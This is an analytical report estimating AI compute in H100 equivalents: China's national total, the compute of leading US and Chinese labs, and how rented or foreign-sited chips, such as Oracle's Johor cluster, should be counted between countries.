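Corvino's estimate, also for ChinaTalk, begins with inference. He calculates that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services in China use 237,000 H100e around the clock. Some 300 million casual users, who send a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e.

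Business use is the largest category of inference, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino based this estimate on OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. If a chip handles 800,000 tokens an hour, processing those tokens takes at least 41,000 H100e. He added a rough allowance for other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones. The 40% figure may be too high, because Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower Chinese prices could explain part of the gap.

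To estimate training compute, Corvino started with DeepSeek's statement that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. He raised this by half because he suspects that Chinese labs understate their compute. He then estimated how many such runs, experiments and failed runs about twenty developers carry out in a year, added video, image and self-driving models, and reached 298 million H100e-hours. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each provides 2,336 hours, so this training requires about 128,000 H100e.

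He combined the two parts in three steps:

1. Inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.
2. Adding the training chips gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.
3. If only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

The last step divides the result by 20%, which multiplies it by five. The 20% is a judgement based on conversations and on figures that others have proposed, and Corvino considers 10 to 30% plausible. The total would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Near 20%, a change of one percentage point changes the total by about 140,000 H100e, which is more than the whole training estimate.

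The steps also count some idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include inference chips waiting for requests and training chips that sit idle for eight months of the year. On average, about 271,000 H100e are in use at any moment (237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training). If these are 20% of the fleet, China has about 1.4 million H100e. The original calculation would work if 20% were the share of chips in active service, but then 80% of China's chips would be in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. By comparison, about 8% of CoreWeave's chips were waiting for power at the end of 2025.

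Even the two totals of 2.8 million describe different things. Corvino divides by the share of chips that China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies rent. Zakaria's figure for chips inside China is 1.8 million, which Corvino's calculation would match if he divided by about 31%. The two men worked separately and compared results only at the end, but their agreement is weak evidence because Corvino could have matched almost any total from 1.9 to 5.6 million by choosing a different plausible percentage. Corvino says they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

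### The official figure

China's National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. The figure comes from its *Digital China Development Report 2025*, as CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports. This is 1,590 exaFLOP/s, where one exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the conversion is:

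1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

If the figure referred to 8-bit operations instead, it would equal only 0.8 million H100e. The 16-bit reading is more likely, because the industry ministry specified 16-bit arithmetic when it announced a total of 2,185 exaFLOP/s for June 2026, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* by the Xinhua reporters 周 and 唐 (2026). The ministry's March figure comes from *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026), and its September figure comes from *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). The table converts all of these figures at the 16-bit rate. The two 2025 totals marked as derived were calculated from the ministry's annual growth rates of 177% and 146%.

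| End of month | ExaFLOP/s | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (derived) | 789 | 0.8 |
| September 2025 (derived) | 1,054 | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 |

The total appears to jump by half in the last quarter of 2025. That would mean about 540,000 H100e of new capacity in three months, even though Nvidia had no official sales in China and Huawei was making about 800,000 chips a year, each slower than an H100. The December figure comes from a different agency, so different methods may explain the jump. The ministry's totals rise by an average of 414 exaFLOP/s a quarter between September 2025 and March 2026, similar to their latest quarterly rise. At that pace, the December total would have been about 1,470 exaFLOP/s, or 1.5 million H100e.

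The official total most likely covers computing facilities inside China, whoever owns the chips, so it should be compared with Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside the country, not his 2.8 million. The official total probably includes older chips and weak inference chips that he left out. It should also include smuggled chips, but only if their owners report them.

How officials collect the numbers is unclear. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reported that at the end of 2025, a new national system could monitor 857,000 petaFLOP/s and assign work to 96,000 petaFLOP/s. Even if all the monitored capacity was for AI, it was only 54% of the official total, so the rest of that total must have come from other records or estimates.

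Replacing Zakaria's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's would raise his count to about 2 million H100e inside China. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore 1.5 to 2 million, though there is a real possibility that heavy smuggling made the total higher. The American companies named in Epoch AI's ownership data held about 15.6 million H100e at the time. If Chinese companies owned all the chips inside China, the American lead by ownership was between about 8 to 1 and 10 to 1. Leaving out smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese brands gives a lead of at least 14 to 1.

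### Licences, memory and Huawei's output in 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes it as the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever cleared for sale there. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. IFP estimated that the licensing rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times as much compute as China could manufacture itself in 2026. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers. This condition is hard to meet when chips are scarce because, as IFP points out, the H200 and the newer Blackwells use much of the same memory and packaging capacity.

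Few of those chips arrived. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that regulatory uncertainty had stalled the shipments while Beijing pushed for domestic hardware. Legal imports had supplied a quarter of the compute inside China by the end of 2025, but they added almost nothing in 2026.

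Huawei has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60%, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, because revenue would grow more slowly than the number of chips if cheaper models made up more of Huawei's sales.

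The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. HBM supplies data much faster than ordinary memory, and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available for each chip model. About 750,000 of the chips are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower Chinese memory and suit the stage of inference in which a model processes a user's request. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or memory smuggled in 2025. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

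The chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units but about two-fifths of the compute, because a 910C is about 50% faster than a 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, so most of that supply won't be available again. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

IFP estimated that a million H200s equal four times what China could make in 2026, which implies Chinese production of only about 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is more than three times as high, and still about twice as high without the chips that need foreign memory. The 950PR probably accounts for much of the difference, since it avoids the HBM shortage.

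The official totals for China rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Huawei would have supplied about 660,000 of that if it produced chips at an even pace. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggling, and chips that buyers had obtained earlier but not yet installed could account for the rest. The world's stock roughly doubled to about 40 million H100e in the same period, so China's share fell from 8% to about 6.5% by the official figures.

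Further enforcement could reduce the compute available to Chinese firms even more. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. It projects that ending H200 licences and effectively blocking smuggling and foreign rentals would increase the US-to-China ratio in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. If the American total stayed the same, this would halve the compute available to Chinese firms.

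## How much compute does each leading lab have?

National totals don't show how many chips any one lab can use. Company accounts seldom show this either, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they run on. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its reported compute bill for the same six months was around $9 billion, most of it rent.

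Analysts therefore have to estimate lab compute indirectly, from the electrical power of the data centres a lab uses, its spending on cloud services, or its likely share of a parent company's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) draws on all three kinds of evidence in its estimates for five American labs. The estimates cover the chips a lab uses for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns them.

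### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the last figure into chips, Epoch AI first has to decide whether it covers only computing equipment or also cooling and other building systems. Technology companies usually quote only the computing equipment's power, and Epoch AI gives this reading a probability of 90%. If OpenAI meant the whole building, the computing equipment would draw less than 1.9 gigawatts, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's figure, and its median estimate after these adjustments is 1.95 gigawatts.

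The next step is to work out which chips used that power, since newer ones do more computing per watt. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. The two extreme cases are:

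- all H100s: 1,950 megawatts ÷ 1,453 watts ≈ 1.34 million H100e
- all GB200s: 1,950 megawatts ÷ 2,090 watts × 2.53 ≈ 2.36 million H100e

A fleet with three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells would have about 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes some older, less efficient A100s. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

OpenAI's spending provides a check. The company reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The formula is:

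H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours)

The calculation has to use the spending rate at the end of the year, because OpenAI was renting far more compute then than in January. If spending grew steadily, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by December 2025. Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million), which implies a price of about $1.70 an hour per H100e.

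The two results differ by only 6% despite using different inputs, which is some evidence that they are accurate. They agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at a particular date, whereas annual spending has to be converted into an estimate for a particular date.

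### The other American labs

| Lab | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI published these medians and ranges in September 2026. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so DeepMind may well have been ahead.

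Anthropic's figure also starts from electrical power, which an OpenAI memo to investors put at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to understate its competitor's capacity, and Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of this power. Trainium2s supply about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs, so the average across all its chips is about 865.

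Anthropic's spending seems too low for that much compute. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo implies that it had almost three-quarters as much power. If Anthropic's spending grew steadily, it would have reached a rate of about $11 billion a year by December. At the $1.70 an hour implied for OpenAI, this would rent only 720,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's range.

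However, counts of Anthropic's chips support the higher figure. Anthropic said in 2026 that it was using more than one million Trainium2s, which alone provide over 650,000 H100e, and it also rents many TPUs and Nvidia chips. So it probably paid less per H100e than OpenAI did, which is plausible because Trainiums and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Its spending may also have risen sharply late in the year.

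The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI research division, depend mostly on how their parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks 69% of them were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. But that half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, so Epoch AI assigns about 35% of it to DeepMind. It also assigns DeepMind about 57% of the other half. The table shows the estimates that follow from these medians.

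| Google's chips at the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Bought but not yet running | 1.56 |
| Cloud: Gemini for business customers | 0.60 |
| Cloud: other customers and other companies' models | 1.11 |
| Internal: DeepMind's research and consumer products | 0.97 |
| Internal: advertising, recommendations and other uses | 0.74 |

DeepMind's two rows add up to slightly less than a third of the compute Google owns. DeepMind's share is largely guesswork, and Epoch AI considers anything from one-third to two-thirds of the running chips plausible. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, serving Gemini's many users would push DeepMind's share well above the 46% in Epoch AI's model, leaving little for Google's advertising business. Google's accounts are a weaker guide. Google reported spending $16.8 billion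 in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development, but it didn't disclose how much of the $16.8 billion paid for compute.

Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, about 1.7 million of them running. Epoch AI assigns half of the running chips to the lab and the rest to Facebook's and Instagram's recommendation systems. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it later hired AI researchers at enormous cost and promised them industry-leading amounts of compute. Epoch AI gives a range of 33 to 80% for the lab's share and adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta was starting to rent from cloud companies.

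The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range because nearly all of the company's compute was in two data centres in Memphis. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and the first part of Colossus 2 had about 278,000. Rented chips and smaller sites made up the rest.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. If the errors in the individual estimates are independent, the total is probably between about 5 and 7.5 million. Because the estimates count working chips, they should be compared with the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, which came to roughly 16 million H100e if installation takes a quarter. The five labs used about 38% of that. If installation takes two quarters, their share would be about half, but CoreWeave's experience suggests that installation was faster.

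OpenAI and Anthropic alone used about 18%. Some of the compute outside the five labs could be used for frontier work, but the labs would have to outbid its current users or wait for their contracts to end.

The five labs' share of all AI chips sold rose from about 22% at the end of 2024 to 31% a year later. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 DeepMind had 420,000 H100e, OpenAI 384,000, Meta's lab 248,000, Anthropic 209,000 and xAI 203,000. Their combined compute, about 1.5 million H100e, roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. The 2024 baseline for the group is shaky because Epoch AI calls its figure for DeepMind's share of Google's chips that year an unprincipled guess.

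The leading labs can't keep increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that together hold 20% of the world's compute quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

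### Chips that two companies can claim

Microsoft uses its own chips to sell access to OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatt figure for OpenAI probably excludes them. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to 2.2 million H100e. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models in the same way, but Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue, so the estimate for Anthropic already includes them. They made up about 10% of its compute in 2025. The table of labs therefore counts such chips for Anthropic but probably not for OpenAI, and counting them for both would put OpenAI further ahead. The case for counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's has weakened, though, because under a contract revised in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of what Microsoft earns from them.

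Because labs rent compute to each other, the compute a lab owns can differ from the compute it has available. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e, starting in October. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but renting out Colossus 1 left only about 1.1 million for its own lab. Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 would lower this further.

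Adding these companies' totals together is accurate only if each chip is counted once. A list that credits Colossus 1 to both its owner, SpaceX, and its user, Anthropic, counts the site's 280,000 H100e twice. The same mistake would distort a national comparison. Adding 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic to the 15.6 million held by the largest American owners would give 18.5 million, but both labs were using chips that other companies owned and that were mostly in the 15.6 million already. Epoch AI assigns just over 1 million H100e to Chinese owners, so this double counting would raise the American lead from about 15 to 1 to about 18 to 1.

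### Growth in 2026

No one has published an estimate for all five labs in late 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch AI researcher Josh You (2026). That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million spent in 2023.

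Spending has become a poorer guide to compute, however, because Anthropic has been paying much more for some of its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes half of Anthropic's spending that quarter to capacity it took on short contracts. Google's deal with SpaceX gives an idea of the prices. Google pays $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 an hour for each, which is well over twice what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025.

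If Anthropic's short-term compute cost as much, $5 billion would have paid for about 500,000 H100e for the quarter. The other $5 billion would have paid for 1.3 million at OpenAI's 2025 price, or 2.2 million at the price of about $1.03 per H100e-hour implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic. The total is roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million H100e, or 1.5 to 2.3 times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The world's stock about doubled in the same nine months, so Anthropic's share may not have grown.

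Forecasts for the end of the year are higher. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also gives 5 gigawatts for Anthropic. Even with the 2025 mix of chips, that much power would support about 4.5 to 5.4 million H100e per lab. Anthropic would have to double its compute within months to reach that range.

Both labs have contracted for much more. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that Anthropic signed deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months, while OpenAI was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030. Such deals can fall through or end early. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and found that either side can end them with 90 days' notice from early 2027. A lab that rents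 chips can gain or lose hundreds of thousands of them within a few months while its country's total stays the same.

### What is known about Chinese labs

No comparable estimates exist for China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, because Epoch's researchers know the American industry better, and Chinese labs disclose very little. The best financial evidence comes from the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

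Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development in the year to September 2025, and that Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Epoch AI assumes that renting an H800, which is about as fast as an H100 in arithmetic, costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, MiniMax used an average of about 5,000 to 11,000 H100 equivalents for research and development, and Z.ai used about 8,000 to 16,000. Neither figure includes chips that serve users, and Z.ai's also excludes hardware it owns.

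OpenAI spent about $5 billion on the same kind of compute in 2024 and about $8 billion in 2025. That is between 23 and 57 times as much as either MiniMax or Zhipu, depending on the year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two Chinese companies combined.

The two companies' bills also cast doubt on Corvino's demand-based estimate of Chinese compute for ChinaTalk. He estimated that all Chinese training and research used about 298 million H100e-hours a year. At the prices above, MiniMax and Z.ai alone paid for 119 to 238 million hours, or 40 to 80% of that total. ByteDance and Alibaba are doing the same work on a larger scale, so Corvino's training figure is probably several times too low.

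For other labs the evidence shows where the compute comes from but hardly ever how much there is. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, looked for clues in recruitment advertisements from six companies:

| Company | Evidence about its compute |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | Runs its own data centres and rents out chips; uses Nvidia chips for inference and is exploring Huawei's |
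| Alibaba | Runs its own data centres and a large cloud business |
| DeepSeek | Has advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia |
| Moonshot | Combines rented cloud compute with data centres of its own |
| MiniMax | Rents its research compute and is hiring people to build data centres |
| Z.ai | Relies mainly on rented compute; trained one small image model entirely on Chinese chips |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training stage of a large model. Blablová and Rahman likewise found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied primarily on Nvidia. The supply of Nvidia chips may therefore limit a lab's training even if the lab has plenty of Huawei chips to serve its users.

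DeepSeek's published training figures give only a minimum for how much compute it has. The 2.788 million H800-hours it reported for V3 are equivalent to about 1,900 chips running for two months. Meta trained a previous-generation model, Llama 3 405B, on 16,000 H100s. But DeepSeek must have had more chips than the V3 run needed, because final runs use less than half of the research compute at every company whose accounts are known.

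### The lead ratio between labs

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, made the best-known statement about the gap at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that American compute may overall "exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude" (10 to 100 times). eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which drew on a newspaper report, changed this to a comparison between American and Chinese labs.

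If Lin meant the two countries, only the low end of his range, a tenfold gap, fits the chip counts. A tenth of the 15.6 million H100e that the largest American companies own is about 1.6 million, in line with estimates of the chips inside China. A hundredth is 156,000, about a third of what China imported legally. If he was comparing labs, the whole range is possible, since a lab with a hundredth to a tenth of OpenAI's compute would have 17,000 to 174,000 H100e. Lin knew his own team's compute well but could only guess at OpenAI's, and he was speaking on stage to make a point about constraints, not reporting a measurement.

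A rough estimate can be built for the largest Chinese lab, which probably belongs to ByteDance or Alibaba. Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting chips rented abroad. Among the American companies in Epoch AI's ownership data, Google holds about a third of the compute and Meta about 15%, so it is reasonable to give the Chinese parent company 10 to 30% of China's. If 70% of its chips are running and its lab gets half of them, as Epoch AI estimates for Google and Meta, the calculation at 20% is:

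2.8 million × 20% × 70% × 50% ≈ 196,000 H100e

OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about nine times as much. The ratio falls to 6 with a parent share of 30% and rises to 18 with 10%. Applying Zakaria's full range for Chinese compute (1.8 to 4.8 million) widens the result to between 3.5 and 28. The true ratio could lie outside that range, because the calculation assumes that a Chinese technology company divides its chips between its lab and its other businesses much as Google and Meta do. Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has disclosed anything that confirms this assumption.

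The claim that no Chinese lab was close to OpenAI is much safer. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, which agrees with the 1.5 to 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. A Chinese lab could have matched OpenAI only by using nearly every AI chip in the country. Even if China's five largest labs had used all 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese companies, the five American labs would still have had more than twice as much compute.

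The gap in research compute is probably wider than the gap in total compute. OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research and development in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100e by the end of the year. Lin said that serving customers took up the vast majority of his team's compute. If a Chinese lab had 196,000 H100e and used 80% of them to serve customers, it would have about 39,000 left for research. OpenAI would then lead it by 23 to 1 in research compute, compared with 9 to 1 in total compute.

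## Which country does a chip count for when it is rented or sits abroad?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies rented more than a third of the compute available to them, much of it in Southeast Asia. A national count can leave these rented chips out of China's total, add them to it, or add them and subtract them from the total of the country whose companies own them. This choice affects the lead ratio more than the uncertainty about how many chips China makes does.

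The most important known case is Oracle's cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The American cloud company uses it to serve ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ChinaTalk calls it the biggest variable in its estimate of China's rented compute, because nobody outside the two companies knows how big the cluster is. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that it holds 100,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, and Oracle owns them all and runs the data centre.

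| Rule | What decides | Country that gets the 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the data centre is | Malaysia |
| Ownership | Who owns the chips | United States |
| Operation | Who runs the data centre | United States |
| Use | Whose work runs on the chips | China |
| Design | Who designed the chips | United States |

The cluster would be 0.6% of the 15.6 million H100e that the largest American owners held at the end of 2025, but 5% of the roughly 2 million inside China. Counting it for China instead of the United States would lower the ratio of the American total to the Chinese total from 7.7 to 7.3, almost entirely because China's total would rise.

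Some arrangements involve more parties. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

### Counting by location

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can impose its rules more easily on a data centre at home than on one abroad, where enforcement is difficult and other states may object. They divide the compute industry into four steps (designing chips, making them, installing them to provide compute, and using that compute) and map where the chips are installed.

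Their study, led from the University of Oxford, is a census of cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres in one area that a provider offers to customers as a single location. In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips.

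| Country | Regions with Nvidia chips | With the H100 (2023) | With the A100 (2020) | With the V100 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| Singapore | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

China leads in the first column, although it had far less AI compute than the United States. The census counts a region with a few hundred old chips the same as one with tens of thousands of new ones. The researchers could not correct for this because cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region highly confidential. The experts they interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any type. The census also leaves out Google's TPUs, private clusters and Oracle, which is not among the six providers covered.

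The columns for individual chips are more informative. Eight of the nine cloud regions that offered the H100 were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore sort countries into a "Compute North" whose chips suit training, a "Compute South" whose older chips are more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Deserts" with no public cloud AI compute.

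Malaysia was in the South, with one region and only V100s. It has since become one of Asia's main data-centre hubs. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the industry at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026.

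Counting chips by location would show a huge increase in Malaysia's compute, although much of that compute serves foreign customers. Malaysia could tax the data centres or refuse them electricity and water, but it has less say over who may use the American chips inside them. When the United States restricted Chinese access to such chips in November 2026, CNA reported that Malaysia told its data centres to comply.

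### Counting by operator

Under the nationality principle, a state can also claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad. This gives the United States a legal claim on a data centre in Johor that an American company runs. Richardson, Yi and colleagues tried to estimate how far such claims extend in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026).

The researchers searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries. They used an AI search tool to find candidates and checked each entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had listed 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They classed a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Chip counts aren't public for most projects, so they used investment as a stand-in for compute.

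| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company (not American or Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of the investment, because their data centres are much larger than average. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States:

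54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

On this estimate, the American government could claim authority over about three-quarters of the world's compute, because it is in the United States or because an American company runs it. Using the 56% figure for AI projects raises that share to 80%.

Synergy's 54% is for large data centres in general, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States. According to Epoch AI's customs and production data, 72% of AI compute is there and about 10% is in China. If American companies run all the compute in the United States, none in China and 56% of the remaining 18%, they run 82% of the world's AI compute. That fits well with the ownership data, in which seven American companies hold 78%.

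The biggest gap in the data is the 36% of investment with no known operator. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for 75% of investment. If they accounted for the same share of the rest, the American share of the world total would be about 88% instead of 76%. But some of the projects were only plans, and 12% had faced delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks.

The Chinese figures are much less reliable. The list includes projects inside China, yet projects operated by Chinese companies account for only 5% of its investment. Taken literally, that would give them 2.3% of the world's capacity (5% of 46%) and produce an American lead of 33 to 1. Richardson and colleagues warn that sensitive projects are underreported, particularly in China, and that their figures probably understate the value of what Chinese companies operate. Their dataset is useful for studying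 American reach into third countries, but not for calculating the size of the American lead.

A government with a legal claim on a data centre does not necessarily control it. When several governments have claims on the same data centre, which one prevails depends on enforcement, international agreements and whether the company cooperates. In Johor, for example, Malaysia could inspect the building, the United States could give Oracle orders, and China could pressure ByteDance.

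The United States also has some control over a chip if an American company designed it. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, including projects without an American operator. American export law still applies to these chips after their first sale, so it can cover a Malaysian company with no American owner or customers.

### How much compute does China rent?

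Chinese companies rent the best chips because they can't legally buy them. BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, confirmed in May that the licence requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered, not where it is operating. So Nvidia could not sell ByteDance its newest chips for use in Johor, but until November 2026 Oracle could buy the same chips, install them in Johor and rent them to ByteDance.

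This was lawful because BIS did not regard remote computing as an export. It said so in a 2009 opinion and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Licences for Nvidia's H200 reportedly limited each Chinese customer to buying 75,000 chips, but customers could rent as many as they liked, including the newer Blackwells, according to King (2026) in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

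The deals reporters have described are small compared with the estimated total. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, lists two with known chip counts. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals come to roughly 43,000 H100e, or 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million.

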